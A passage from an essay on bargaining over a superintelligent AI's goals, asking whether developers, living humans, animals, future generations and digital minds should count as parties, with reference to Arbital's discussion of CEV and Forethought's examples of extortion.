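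The sceptic's forecast seems better. No focal point can make a developer accept a millionth of the universe if racing gives it a 2 per cent chance of everything. But people without power need to agree on something to resist those who have it, and a simple rule helps them agree. Giving the developers a fifth and sharing the rest equally would also be simple, and in the example it would nearly satisfy the racers. But somebody would soon ask why the developers should get a fifth instead of a quarter.

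The Arbital commenter who saw equal weights as only one candidate among several accepts that growing wealth can settle the conflict between people who just want happy, normal lives. But many people have preferences about the world as a whole, and satisfying one person's preferences uses resources that another would have used differently.

### Those who cannot bargain

Bargaining solutions divide the gains among the parties but don't determine who counts as a party. If people are included because they might otherwise fight or withdraw support, that reason doesn't apply to chickens. Humans kill about 200 million of them every day, according to Forethought. Groups of people who suffered discrimination made progress partly by protesting and striking, which chickens can't do.

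Arbital gives several reasons to leave other mammals out of CEV. People might be wrong to think that they matter morally, and if mammals do matter, extrapolated humans can decide to protect them. Extrapolated animals might want terrible things. Animals also aren't sponsoring the project and can't get angry about being left out.

The last of these reasons would also exclude very young children and tribes that have never heard of AI, but Arbital includes them. It argues that ignoring powerless living people would be unkind, that they will be present in the future the AI creates, and that their relatives might take offence. Including every living human also keeps the boundary simple. The appeal to kindness is a moral reason, and it also applies to animals if they can suffer. Many animals will be present in that future too. So the strategic argument alone doesn't lead to equal weights for all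 living humans and nobody else.

People who care about animals can bargain on their behalf. Suppose they control 1 per cent of the universe, and everybody else has constant returns to resources. If sparing animals would reduce the others' utility by 0.1 per cent, perhaps because they slightly prefer real meat to a perfect copy, the minority can compensate them with about 0.1 per cent of the universe, a tenth of its share. If the reduction were 2 per cent, the minority would not have enough to compensate them, and the animals would go unprotected.

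Arbital expects those with the advantage to give up little, since few people would get much out of hurting animals once a superintelligence could give them almost anything else. It considers it reasonable for someone who wants animals protected to have to spend some of her influence on it. Few people would think it reasonable for relatives to have to do the same to keep children safe. Making people trade influence or resources for such protections also invites extortion. Forethought describes Alice, who doesn't care about animals, threatening to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob, who does, hands over resources. She gains more from the threat if he is willing to hand over more.

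The parties could agree to prevent animal suffering without letting animals help choose the AI's goals. The larvae of many ichneumon wasps eat their hosts alive, and Arbital uses these wasps as an example of a creature whose extrapolated wishes might be thoroughly alien. The parties would have to agree to protect animals before the AI's goals became permanent, or rely on extrapolated humans to care enough about them.

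Future generations depend on other people's concern in the same way, because people who don't exist yet can't object to a bargain. Digital minds could be in a worse position than either. Forethought warns that designers could make them enjoy their servitude and never complain, so even people willing to give something up to protect them might not realise anything was wrong.
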